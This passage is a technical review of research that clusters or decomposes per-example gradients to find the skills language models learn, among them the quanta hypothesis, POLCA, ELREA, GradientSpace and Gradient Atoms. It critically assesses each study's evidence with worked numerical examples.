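But what the predictions in a cluster share could be as simple as the preceding word. Two predictions of a comma after "however" are likely to have similar gradients, because the shared last word makes their activations similar and the shared next token makes their errors similar. The same applies to predicting a colon after a CSS property, or "time" after "Once upon a". For a small model, the whole skill may be remembering which token usually follows a phrase. In that case, grouping by skill is the same as grouping by shared tokens, and these clusters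 can't help to choose between the two explanations.

The clusters with varied tokens are better evidence. Continuing a count requires information from further back in the text, and a single shared output token cannot explain that cluster. But numbers may have similar vectors in the output layer, and the examples also all look like lists. The cluster of nouns from TinyStories is stronger evidence, because its correct tokens include parts of words as different as "sunflower", "door" and "letter".

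QDG's trouble with induction counts against the idea that gradients group predictions by mechanism. Induction means continuing a sequence by copying what followed it earlier in the text, and language models are good at it. If "A B C" has appeared once and "A B" appears again, the model predicts C. In the interview, Michaud uses the circuit that does this as his main example of a discrete algorithm inside a network. Yet he and his colleagues removed many induction examples before clustering, partly because they were so common and partly because QDG had trouble grouping them in early experiments. Grouping by mechanism should have put these examples in one large cluster, whereas grouping mainly by shared tokens should scatter them, because the copied token can be anything. The difficulty fits grouping by tokens better, though the paper gives no details of those early experiments.

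A direct test would hold the output token and the last few words fixed and vary the reason for the prediction. For example, a model might predict a line break because a line has reached its maximum length or because a list item has ended. If the gradients still separated these cases when the preceding words matched, that would be much stronger evidence that the model computes the two predictions differently. It would also help to test a simple rule based on the last two words and the next token, and report how many of the 400 clusters it can reproduce.

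### Do cluster sizes follow the predicted power law?

The hypothesis predicts how cluster size should vary with rank. Among the first six Pythia models, the loss was proportional to model size to the power −0.083. If α is 0.083, the frequency of the quanta should be proportional to rank to the power −1.083. On a log-log plot of cluster size against rank, the points should fall on a line of slope about −1.08.

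Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with many different numbers of clusters, because nobody knows the right number in advance. They then measured the slope of the combined outer edge of the resulting curves, which was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, based partly on a simulation with artificial gradients, so the difference of 0.16 is within the margin of error.

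This is weak support for the hypothesis. The scaling exponent is the slope minus 1, so a small relative error in the slope becomes a large relative error in the exponent. Making a model ten times larger reduces the extra loss by 17% if the exponent is 0.083, and by 42% if it is 0.24, as the clusters imply. With an uncertainty of 0.2, the exponent could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44.

QDG also failed to recover the true slope of −1.4 when Michaud and colleagues applied it to a network trained on their artificial dataset. Gradients from the same task were more similar on average than gradients from different tasks, as QDG requires, but the slope of the cluster sizes was about −1.1. This error occurred even though the quanta certainly exist in this dataset and each example uses only one.

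Even a precise match would leave other explanations open. Word frequencies in ordinary text also follow a power law with an exponent near −1 (Zipf's law). If the clusters mostly grouped predictions by their output token, their sizes could fall at a similar rate without any quanta. The sample also doesn't represent the language well, because it contains only confident predictions and leaves out many cases of copying. Michaud called the result "very tentative" in the interview.

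### The hypothesis and the method since 2023

Later work uses the hypothesis without settling whether it is true. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it as an idealized setting to prove that more expressive architectures can scale better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a law for how loss depends jointly on model size and the amount of unique data. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model of Michaud and colleagues predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. The same problem appeared on the paper's own artificial dataset. The theory predicted that loss would fall with the number of training steps to the power −0.29, but the measured exponent was −0.45, because rare tasks took less extra time to learn than the theory assumed.

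One possible reason is that quanta depend on one another. Michaud and colleagues treat them as independent in the original model, but acknowledge that a hierarchy might make more sense. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points to several accounts of such dependence, including one in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

The clustering method has had fewer direct successors. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) grouped contexts using activations, gradients or both from Pythia-70M, the same small model named by its full parameter count. For each cluster, it then identified a circuit, the set of internal features that the predictions depend on. The method produced thousands of circuits, but the paper leaves their evaluation as an open problem.

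*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) later examined one of these circuits, which increments sequences, and found one group of features that help to recognize an opening bracket and another that contains induction features. A behaviour that looks like one skill may therefore draw on several more general parts, including the copying mechanism that QDG had trouble with. If quanta exist, they may be smaller than the behaviours that the clusters display.

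*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) adds a kind of check that the original experiment lacked. It treats each cluster as a hypothesis that its examples rely on a similar mechanism, finds a circuit for the cluster and measures how faithfully the circuit accounts for the model's behaviour on new examples. In mixtures of different tasks given to GPT-2, every cluster contained examples from a single task, and each circuit worked well for some of the examples but not others. Separating known tasks that the researchers had mixed together is easier than finding unknown skills in ordinary text.

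*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes quanta as "a very similar idea" to its own clusters, but it uses susceptibilities instead of gradients. Susceptibilities measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. The paper's results held up under reasonable changes of settings, although the exact boundaries between clusters could move. No one seems to have published a repetition of the original gradient experiment on a model with billions of parameters.

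Michaud and colleagues describe QDG as "neither very principled nor scalable". They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that the assumption that each token relies on a single quantum is likely unrealistic. If a prediction draws equally on two quanta whose gradients are orthogonal, its own gradient lies halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. QDG has to either put this token in one cluster and ignore its link to the other or, if there are enough tokens like it, give the combination its own cluster. In that case, the number of clusters would no longer match the number of quanta.

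## Following gradients through training to separate several skills in one example

QDG puts each polygenic token in a single cluster, even though predicting the token takes several skills. For example, a model that adds three-digit numbers one digit at a time has to add 0 and 2 and also carry a 1 from the ones column to get the tens digit of 907 + 526 = 1,433. QDG can group this prediction with other tens digits or with other carries, but not both. It also can't show whether the model learned these skills at different times, because it takes gradients only from the finished model.

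*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) follows each example through training and divides the change in its loss among directions in weight space. The same example can then belong to different groups along different directions. The paper's method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), extends loss change allocation, which Lan, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2019 to divide the change in a model's total loss among its individual weights.

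Like Michaud and colleagues, Kangaslahti and colleagues argue that a smooth loss curve can hide many sudden improvements, but they expect each improvement to be limited to some directions as well as some examples. If several examples improve at the same time along the same direction, they probably rely on the same newly learned skill.

### From gradients to curves

Let gₜ(z) be the gradient of example z at checkpoint t, Δwₜ the movement of the weights up to the next checkpoint, and b a direction in weight space, written as a vector of length 1. To first order, movement along b changes the loss on z by

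(b·gₜ(z)) (b·Δwₜ)

For a complete set of perpendicular directions, one for each weight, these products add up to the whole first-order change in the loss. Loss change allocation uses the individual weights as directions. POLCA uses a few dozen directions that each combine many weights:

1. At a series of checkpoints, find the direction in which the average training loss curves most sharply, which is the top eigenvector of the Hessian. Exclude the directions already chosen, so that each new one is perpendicular to them.
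2. Project each example's gradient and the movement of the weights onto each direction, and multiply the two numbers.
3. Add a correction for curvature, ½hₜ(z)(b·Δwₜ)², where hₜ(z) is the curvature of the loss on z along b.
4. Add up the results over the checkpoints. Each example now has one curve per direction, which shows how much its loss has changed through movement along that direction.
5. Drop every direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run. For each remaining direction, drop the examples whose own loss rose along it.
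6. Cluster the remaining curves separately for each direction with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of similar curves, works out the number of groups itself and leaves isolated curves unassigned.

Computing the curvature separately for every example would take too long. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore take the curvature of the average loss along b and scale it by how much the example's gradient changed along b, relative to the average gradient. If the change in the average gradient matches its curvature, the first-order term and the correction together reduce to

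½ [b·gₜ(z) + b·gₜ₊₁(z)] (b·Δwₜ)

The correction uses the mean of the example's gradients before and after the step. In the two-weight model from the first section, it gives the exact change in test loss, −0.095, whereas the first-order formula gave −0.100. In practice, the correction made little difference to the curves.

Suppose the weights move by (0.2, 0.1) between two checkpoints. For each of three examples, the table shows the loss change due to movement along each axis, ignoring curvature.

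| Example | Gradient | Change along first axis | Change along second axis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, −2) | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| B | (−1, −8) | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| C | (−4, −8) | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

A and B have the same total change, so their losses alone don't distinguish them. But A improved mainly along the first axis and B along the second. C matches A along the first axis and B along the second, so POLCA can group it with both. Clustering the gradients by cosine would put C in only one group, probably with B (0.94) instead of A (0.80).

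The movement b·Δwₜ is the same for every example, so apart from the curvature correction, examples differ along a direction only because their gradients differ. POLCA in effect describes each example by its projected gradients from many checkpoints, each weighted by how far the model moved after that checkpoint.

### Finding carries in addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the method on the addition of two three-digit numbers, a task that *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) had also used. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters for 10,000 steps and followed 5,000 output tokens from 1,250 sums. They added a new direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50. For each direction, step 5 of the method removed an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens, so about half the tokens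 gained nothing from a typical direction.

The digit positions have very different loss curves, and clustering the plain curves largely separated them. Carries were harder to find. For each type of curve, the table shows the cluster with the highest share of carries and the fraction of all carry tokens it contained, excluding any that HDBSCAN left unassigned.

| Curves | Share of carries in best cluster | Fraction of carries found |
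|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.514 | 0.771 |
| Squared gradient along each direction | 0.664 | 0.947 |
| Loss change allocation, 50 largest weights | 0.792 | 0.772 |
| POLCA, first-order only | 0.948 | 0.767 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 |

If the input digits are random, about 47% of the tokens in the tens and hundreds places involve a carry, so the best cluster from the plain loss curves was hardly better than a random sample of those tokens. The comparison favours POLCA, because plain loss produced only two clusters, while POLCA's figure is the best from all the clusters along all its directions. But luck can't explain the gap, because the minimum cluster size was 150 tokens, and the best of 150 random groups of that size would contain about 58% carries. POLCA's next two clusters reached 94.6% and 90.3%.

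This result is also relevant to the dispute about surface form. In the thousands place, a carry means that the correct token is 1, so Kangaslahti and colleagues counted only clusters whose carries were mostly in the tens and hundreds places. There, the correct token can be any digit, and with random inputs each digit is about equally likely with or without a carry. A shared output token therefore can't explain these clusters, though it could explain most of the clusters that Michaud and colleagues found. To detect a carry, the model has to use the digits to the right of the current column.

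Still, addition is an easy case. Kangaslahti and colleagues knew which skill to look for and could pick the cluster that matched it best, whereas someone without labels wouldn't know which clusters to trust. They also chose the clustering settings and the type of direction that worked best on this task, so the figures are probably optimistic. Their evidence only shows which tokens are in the clusters. If the model learned to carry by moving along one of these directions, undoing that movement should damage carrying more than other parts of addition.

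The carry clusters show the kind of separation the method was designed for. One cluster along the first direction consisted almost entirely of thousands digits, while 90% of another along the second direction were carries from several digit positions, so a thousands digit with a carry can belong to both.

The evidence that these skills appeared suddenly is weaker. For each curve, Kangaslahti and colleagues found the step where the change over the next 100 steps most exceeded the change over the previous 100. They counted a cluster as having a hidden breakthrough if the average of these steps came after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened. By this measure, 35.5% of POLCA's clusters had one, compared with 1.9% for loss change allocation and none for plain loss. But every curve has a sharpest bend, and the test sets no minimum size for it. As written, the formula also picks the point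 where a falling loss levels off, not where the fall begins. The result therefore shows that the curves in many clusters bent late in training, but not that they bent abruptly.

### Grammar in English text

To study ordinary language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. They computed 30 directions and dropped four because the average loss rose along them. Of the remaining 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label.

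The labels came from a program that tags parts of speech. For a token and each of the three tokens before it, the program found the smallest set of tags that covered 70% of the cluster. A label was simple if it needed no more than two tags. For instance, a cluster would be labelled "one token after punctuation" if more than 70% of its tokens came straight after a comma. Kangaslahti and colleagues then refined the labels by hand, using the most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster. The table gives the refined labels for three directions.

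| Direction | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 10 | Punctuation after a noun phrase; a noun within a noun phrase; "of" |
| 13 | "from" or "the" after a sentence's first clause; a repeated line break; a comma after a parenthetical phrase |
| 23 | An appositive noun phrase; another phrase after a comma; a repeated line break |

Clustering the plain loss curves gave only two groups, one of padding tokens and one of tokens that continue a noun. POLCA finds more structure, but much of it is local, such as "of" and repeated line breaks. The labelling method can only detect patterns within four tokens, and Kangaslahti and colleagues point out that it misses many skills that people would recognize. The directions without simple labels may contain some of these skills. It is hard to judge whether 22 out of 26 directions is a high number without knowing how often random groups of tokens would get a simple label,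 especially since a direction counts if even one of its clusters gets such a label.

The most interesting direction, 23, separates appositives from other phrases that follow commas. An appositive is a phrase that renames the noun before it, like "a type of diacritic" in "a diaeresis, a type of diacritic". The loss on appositives tended to fall when the loss on the other phrases rose, and vice versa, although both fell overall. The phrases look similar but have different grammatical functions, so the separation suggests that gradients depend on more than the preceding comma. But Kangaslahti and colleagues did not hold the predicted word constant, and appositives often begin with "a" or "the", so the separation could still come from differences in the predicted words.

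### Why the choice of directions matters

Rotating the axes in a POLCA analysis changes the clusters but not the totals. In the three-example table, rotating both axes by 45 degrees splits A's loss change into −0.9 and −0.1, and C's into −1.8 and +0.2. A and C matched exactly along the old first axis but don't match along either new axis. POLCA would also drop C from the clustering along the new second axis, because C's loss rises there.

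The case for Hessian directions goes back to *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), which found that the gradient soon lies mostly within the few directions of highest curvature, and that these directions change slowly. This suggested that most learning happens there. But *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces* calls the alignment spurious. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that a partly trained network's training loss stops falling when the network can move only along the sharpest directions, but falls as in normal training when it can move only along the others.

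One explanation is that the weights swing back and forth along the steepest directions, which produces large gradients but little lasting progress. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Step 5 of their method removes directions along which the average loss rises, and they collect new directions throughout training to try to include some that matter in the long run.

They also tried other directions on the addition task. With 50 random perpendicular directions, carries still made up 90.2% of the best cluster, though it contained fewer of them, so dividing the loss along almost any set of directions seems to help a lot. But only 3.1% of clusters had a late breakthrough with random directions, compared with 35.5% with the Hessian directions. When they computed the Hessian directions from the same checkpoints in a random order, carries made up only 85.6% of the best cluster, less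 than with random directions. Changing the order of the checkpoints made a difference of nearly 12 points, so smaller gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

Perpendicular directions may also be the wrong choice. If two skills change overlapping sets of weights, their natural directions may not be perpendicular, and a single Hessian direction may mix several concepts. Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice of directions an open question.

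Scale is another obstacle. The addition experiment recorded values at least every 20 steps, so it needed at least 2.5 million token gradients, about as many as the 2.56 million tokens in the training run itself. For a model with seven billion parameters, each direction would take up 14 gigabytes, as much as a full gradient, so 50 directions would take up 700 gigabytes. Saving 500 checkpoints would add another 7,000 gigabytes. Saving checkpoints less often would take less space but give less detailed curves. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that directions which take less computation than Hessian eigenvectors would work nearly as well, but random directions did poorly on late breakthroughs, which shows that how well such directions work depends on what one wants to find.

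### Loss histories and complete gradient records

Recording only the loss on each example at each checkpoint takes far less computation, since it needs no gradients. Chen and colleagues tried this on puzzles such as "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y; what is b?". They treated each of the five positions in the chain of reasoning as a separate skill. They trained a model ten times on different random mixtures of the skills and recorded the loss on 500 puzzles at 120 checkpoints in each run, so each puzzle had 1,200 losses as its features.

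Clustering these features with k-means recovered the correct skill for 61.0% of the puzzles. Clustering a trained model's internal representations recovered 38.4%, and representations from models without this training gave about 25%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The timing of learning therefore contained information that was harder to find in the representations. But the method used ten runs, and in the addition experiment, loss histories from a single run did not reveal carries. Varying the mixtures across the ten runs probably helped, because a skill that is common in one run and rare in another has a different loss history in each. Chen and colleagues did not test gradients, and their method doesn't separate several skills within one example because it assigns each puzzle to only one cluster.

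At the other extreme, researchers have recorded how each training example changed each weight in small three-layer language models, leaving out the embedding and output layers. For a run on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the record filled 882 gigabytes. The researchers then looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that changed a neuron the most. One neuron in the last layer had changed most on texts containing "war". Switching it off changed 56% of the 232 predictions that involved "war". The neuron's activations had not revealed this connection.

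The approach linked specific words to only about 2% of the neurons outside the attention layers, almost all of them late in the network, and found nothing useful in the attention layers. Because it looked for large changes to individual weights, it would also miss a skill that changes many weights slightly, which POLCA's combined directions can detect. A similar record for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take up about 490 exabytes without compression.

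### Do shared gradients help a model generalise?

These methods use gradients to find out what a model has learned, while Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) use them to study why it learned a particular feature. They split the gradient of next-token prediction into components and estimate how much each contributed to features that seem unnecessary for predicting the next token. One example is the representation of the board in OthelloGPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Their method explains features that researchers have already identified, whereas POLCA looks for groups without starting from a list of skills.

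In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, a 2026 workshop paper, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose more broadly that language models generalise because training discovers gradients that many examples share. These gradients lead to solutions that work for all of those examples. They tested the idea by studying how circuits emerge during training, and report that it can explain both circuit emergence and generalisation.

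This is plausible because training averages gradients. Suppose each of 100 examples has a gradient with a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 3, and the individual parts point in unrelated directions. The shared part makes up only 10% of each gradient's squared length, and any two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.10. In the average, the shared part keeps its length while the individual parts combine to a length of about 0.3, so the shared part makes up 92% of the average gradient's squared length. A weak similarity that a clustering method could easily miss can therefore determine most of a training step.

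The gradients of different examples can also oppose each other. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) proposes that the loss starts to fall more slowly when this opposition becomes systematic, because progress on some examples then cancels progress on others. The mirrored curves along direction 23 may be a small case of this. Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect on addition problems. A model trained on a mixture of ones and tens digits reached the same low loss on ones digits in 32% fewer steps than a model trained on ones digits alone, although the ones digit doesn't depend on the tens. This fits the idea that shared updates help, but Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the gradients were similar.

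Averaging gradients strengthens whatever the examples have in common, whether that is a general skill or frequent use of commas. Shared gradients can explain why a model learns one solution for many examples, but they don't by themselves show that this solution will work on new ones.

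## Grouping and decomposing the gradients of fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning data usually mixes many kinds of task, and gradients from different tasks can cancel when training averages them. One remedy is to group examples whose gradients point in similar directions and train a separate LoRA adapter on each group. Such methods evaluate their clusters by how well the resulting models answer questions. Rosser's *Gradient Atoms* instead looks for directions that many examples share, and tests each direction by adding it to the model's weights.

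### One adapter per cluster

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called ELREA in *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters*. It trains one adapter on all the data for two epochs, then converts each example's gradients into Adam updates, as LESS does. It compresses these updates to 8,192 numbers, averages them over the two checkpoints and scales the result to length 1. BIRCH, a clustering algorithm suited to large datasets, first divides the examples into five clusters and then splits any that are more than five times the size of the smallest, which usually gives 8 to 10 clusters. ELREA then trains a separate copy of the first adapter on each cluster for two more epochs.

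ELREA compares a new prompt's gradient with the average gradient of each cluster. It then combines the outputs of all the adapters, giving more weight to those whose clusters match the prompt more closely. Because a new prompt has no answer yet, ELREA computes gradients from the loss on the prompt's tokens alone, and it does the same during clustering. Two training examples with the same prompt and opposite answers therefore have the same gradient.

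Li and colleagues tested ELREA on Gemma-2b, a two-billion-parameter model, with adapters of two sizes (rank 8 and rank 64). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Mathematics, rank 8 | Mathematics, rank 64 | General reasoning, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, all data | 18.61 | 26.39 | 30.47 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 19.46 | 26.94 | 30.63 |
| Random clusters of the same sizes | 20.30 | 26.87 | 31.14 |
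| Gradient clusters, equal weights | 20.16 | 26.48 | 30.83 |
| ELREA | 20.41 | 27.33 | 31.44 |

Random clusters produced 94%, 51% and 69% of ELREA's gains over a single adapter. In the first column, ELREA leads random clusters by 0.11 points, or about four questions out of roughly 3,280, a total inferred from the percentages. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the extra training and averaging several models, which random clusters also provide.

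The choice of clustering algorithm mattered at least as much as the use of gradients. At rank 64, k-means scored 27.00. BIRCH scored 26.27, worse than random clusters, when Li and colleagues first reduced the gradients to 256 principal components. On a stronger nine-billion-parameter model, ELREA's gain over a single adapter shrank to 0.49 points at rank 8 and 0.21 at rank 64.

### Clustering without compression

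Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *GradientSpace*, argue that random projection discards useful information and that running every adapter on every prompt is too slow. Their method clusters the full LoRA gradients without storing them all:

1. Train an adapter on a random 5% of the data.
2. Compute gradients for a small validation set and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions that account for most of their squared length.
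3. Run k-means within those directions, and choose the number of clusters with the best silhouette score. This score compares how close examples are to their own cluster and to the nearest other one.
4. Go through the whole dataset in small batches. Assign each gradient to the cluster centre with which it has the highest cosine, and move the centre slightly towards the average of its recent members. Repeat until the centres settle, then assign every example one last time.
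5. Train one adapter on each cluster, and train a small text classifier, the router, to choose a single adapter for each new prompt.

The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-7B on three datasets: a mixture of finance, stories, code and mathematics; GSM8K, a set of school word problems; and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Method | Mixture | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, all data | 48.1 | 47.6 | 28.4 |
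| Random clusters | 38.3 | 35.4 | 24.3 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 53.3 | 53.1 | 32.9 |
| ELREA | 56.2 | 52.4 | 41.8 |
| GradientSpace | 59.1 | 54.7 | 46.8 |

Random clusters helped in ELREA's tests but badly hurt performance in GradientSpace's. On GSM8K, they scored below the 40.6 that the original model reached without fine-tuning. One reason is that ELREA's adapters had all trained on the full dataset and answered together. In GradientSpace's tests, a single adapter answers after training on little more than its own cluster, and no router can learn to predict a random assignment. Random clusters are therefore an easy baseline to beat.

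Clustering by text embeddings is a fairer comparison, and GradientSpace outperformed it by 5.8, 1.6 and 13.9 points. This is better evidence than ELREA's that gradients are useful for dividing training data, although the embedding method always used five clusters while GradientSpace set the number automatically. GradientSpace's lead over ELREA doesn't show that avoiding compression helps, because the two methods also train and combine their adapters differently.

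Sridharan and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced conflict between gradients, and state a theorem that no cluster's gradients vary more than those of the whole dataset. In general, this holds only for the average over clusters. For example, if 90 examples have a one-dimensional gradient of 0, five have +10 and five have −10, the variance of the whole set is 10, but a cluster of the ten examples with nonzero gradients has a variance of 100. The proof rules out such cases by assuming that the algorithm minimises the largest variance in any cluster, or splits a cluster only when this doesn't increase the variance, but the procedure above does neither.

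In the mixed dataset, GradientSpace found seven clusters, some of which closely match the original sources. The typical words of one cluster include "stock", "tax" and "loan", and those of another include "happy", "little" and "girl". Two clusters mix sources. One combines "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate", and the other combines "prime" and "matrix" with "array" and "loop". Sridharan and colleagues take this as a sign that clusters reflect the function of a text more than its source. The mixed clusters might contain problems that need a step-by-step procedure, or just texts that look like code, and lists of frequent words aren't enough to tell which.

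The router, which uses only the text of the prompt, had an accuracy of 99.4%. A simpler rule, which picks the cluster whose average text embedding is closest to the prompt's, reached 95.1%. If accuracy here means agreement with the gradient clusters, which the router is trained to predict, then almost everything that separates the clusters is visible in the prompt. Sridharan and colleagues found little relation between text similarity and gradient similarity in individual sentence pairs, but the two seem to agree closely at the level of whole clusters.

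### Recovering the author of a solution

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, use gradient clusters to make a model's repeated attempts at a problem more varied. A model often sticks to one approach and so makes the same mistake each time. Suppose one approach solves a problem 20% of the time and another never does. If the model uses the first approach in only 5% of its attempts, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success. With five attempts for each approach, the chance is 67%. Mode-conditioning forces such a split by training a separate model on each group of solutions, or by training one model with a prompt label that identifies the group.

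Wu and colleagues tested whether gradients could reveal which training solutions use which approach. They clustered the gradients of solutions to problems from NuminaMath, a mathematics collection. The solutions came from two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and the clustering identified which model wrote each one with an F1 score of 98.7%. F1 combines the share of a group that a method finds with the share of its assignments to that group that are correct, and 100% is perfect.

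Rosser cites this figure as confirmation that gradient clustering recovers "functional groupings". But the known groups were the two models that wrote the solutions, not skills or types of problem. Both models solved problems from the same collection, so subject matter probably didn't separate the groups. The solutions may have differed in reasoning, but they could also have differed in wording, layout and length. Wu and colleagues don't report how well a simple classifier could tell the groups apart using such surface features.

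They also applied the method to NuminaMath data without known groups. Clustering the gradients and training on the clusters separately improved the chance of getting at least one correct answer in repeated attempts by up to 10%. It is unclear how much of this improvement depended on the gradients, because they tried random groups only on another task, Countdown. There, a model combines given numbers to reach a target, and the training solutions used one of two known search methods. Random groups also sometimes helped on Countdown, though less than dividing the solutions by search method.

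A performance gain is evidence about cluster membership only if the comparison uses the same number and sizes of clusters, the same training and the same method of answering. If gradient clusters still perform better, their members must share something that makes them useful to train on together. That could be a skill, but a common source, author or layout could have the same effect.

### Dictionary learning

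Like QDG, all three methods place each example in one cluster, although a request for a bulleted list of Python commands involves both lists and code. Sparse dictionary learning allows for this by describing each gradient as a combination of a few shared directions, called atoms:

ĝᵢ ≈ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ dⱼ

Here ĝᵢ is the prepared gradient of example i, dⱼ is an atom, and the coefficient αᵢⱼ says how much of that atom the gradient contains. The usual algorithm chooses the atoms and coefficients to minimise the sum over all examples of

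½ |ĝᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ dⱼ|² + γ Σⱼ |αᵢⱼ|

while limiting each atom to length 1. The first term measures how badly the combination reproduces the gradient. The second penalises large coefficients and makes many of them exactly zero. The algorithm alternates between finding the best coefficients for the current atoms and improving the atoms for the current coefficients.

Suppose the atoms are (1,0) for lists and (0,1) for code, and the penalty γ is 0.1. A gradient of (0.8, 0.6) gets coefficients of 0.7 and 0.5, so the example counts towards both atoms. A gradient of (0.998, 0.06) gets 0.898 and 0, because its second component is smaller than γ. K-means is the special case in which each example has one coefficient of 1 and the rest are 0, so it would have to assign the first gradient to either lists or code.

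### What Gradient Atoms found

Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 prompts with answers, including arithmetic, grammar correction, classification, code and creative writing. The LoRA adapter had 2.2 million trainable weights in 136 matrices. For each matrix, Rosser used EK-FAC to find the 50 directions of highest estimated curvature and kept each gradient's preconditioned coordinates along them, giving 136 × 50 = 6,800 numbers per example. Rosser then scaled these vectors to length 1 and fitted a dictionary of 500 atoms to them. The whole process took about 25 minutes, including less than three minutes on eight graphics cards to compute the gradients.

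Keeping the steepest directions is almost the opposite of the approach of Lee and colleagues, who removed the 50 directions along which their gradients varied most. Preconditioning can't restore the directions that the projection discarded, so the atoms may not capture a skill that mainly changes the weights along flatter directions.

Rosser scored each atom by its coherence, the mean cosine similarity between the gradients of the 20 examples that used it most. The scores were computed on the original gradients, with 2.2 million numbers each, so a high score can't be an artefact of the compression. Of the 500 atoms, 43 scored above 0.1, and five of those scored above 0.5. Rosser describes most of the atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures.

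The table describes some of the 50 most coherent atoms, which Rosser labelled by reading the same top 20 examples.

| Rank | Description | Coherence | Examples using the atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short factual answers | 0.725 | 139 |
| 2 | Grammar and sentence editing | 0.672 | 110 |
| 3 | Yes/no or true/false answers | 0.647 | 156 |
| 4 | Simple arithmetic | 0.643 | 124 |
| 5 | Classification into several categories | 0.614 | 176 |
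| 9 | Code, translations and set operations | 0.298 | 49 |
| 14 | Requests for missing input | 0.230 | 57 |
| 16 | Code in several languages | 0.201 | 25 |
| 41 | Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 143 |
| 42 | Numbered lists | 0.103 | 46 |

Rosser concludes that atoms capture types of task, not topics such as science or history. The labels support this, although a task such as answering yes or no may be little more than an answer format. Long answers alone don't explain the high scores, since several of the most coherent atoms involve very short answers.

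*Gradient Atoms* doesn't report the coherence of randomly chosen groups, so a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues found a small average direction in ordinary instruction-following examples, which suggests that two random examples would have a mean cosine of about 0.02, though they used a different model. If Gemma is similar, even the two list atoms score well above that level. But the scores cover only the top 20 examples, and the other 123 in the bulleted-list atom may have less in common.

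Three of the 50 most coherent atoms involve grammar correction and five involve code generation. Rosser suggests that the atoms within each group may reflect different levels of sentence complexity or different families of programming language. They may also divide one broad pattern arbitrarily, since a dictionary with many atoms can often describe the same data in several ways. Refitting the dictionary from different random starting points would show which atoms are stable, but Rosser doesn't report doing this.

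The sparsity penalty γ also affects the results. With γ = 0.1, the median atom appeared in about 100 examples, so each example used roughly ten atoms if the median is typical. With γ = 0.01, the median rose to about 2,500 examples, or about 250 atoms per example, and the atoms mixed unrelated patterns. With γ = 1, all the coefficients were zero, which would happen with any data. The dot product of a gradient of length 1 and an atom of length at most 1 can't exceed 1, so using any atom adds at least as much to the penalty as it removes from the reconstruction error.

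### Changing behaviour with an atom

An atom can also be converted back into a change to all 2.2 million LoRA weights. Rosser did this for five atoms, using five strengths in each of two directions, for ten settings per atom. Rosser tested each atom on 100 questions, of which about 60 invited the behaviour and the rest were neutral, and used simple text patterns to detect the behaviour. For example, a reply counted as a bulleted list if at least two of its lines began with a bullet, dash or asterisk. The table shows the share of replies with the behaviour before the change, and the highest and lowest shares across the ten settings.

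| Behaviour | Coherence | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Requests for clarification | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists is the most impressive result, and their share changed steadily with the strength in both directions. Rosser also states that all five behaviours fell to near zero. Three did, and arguably numbered lists did too, but code fell only from 42% to 28%.

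Reporting the best of ten settings exaggerates small effects. With 100 independent replies and a true rate of 50%, each measured share has a standard error of five points, and the highest of ten would be about eight points too high on average. The increases of one point for numbered lists and five for clarification requests are therefore little evidence of a real effect. Reusing the same questions probably reduces the noise, but by an unknown amount. Chance can't explain a rise of 61 points or a fall of 50.

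The large falls may also have occurred because the model was damaged and stopped doing almost anything in particular. A text pattern can't distinguish this from the loss of one behaviour. Rosser notes that the model became incoherent at high strengths of the yes/no atom. With the clarification atom, the model stopped asking for the missing input when a request was incomplete, but it answered "Okay." rather than doing anything useful.

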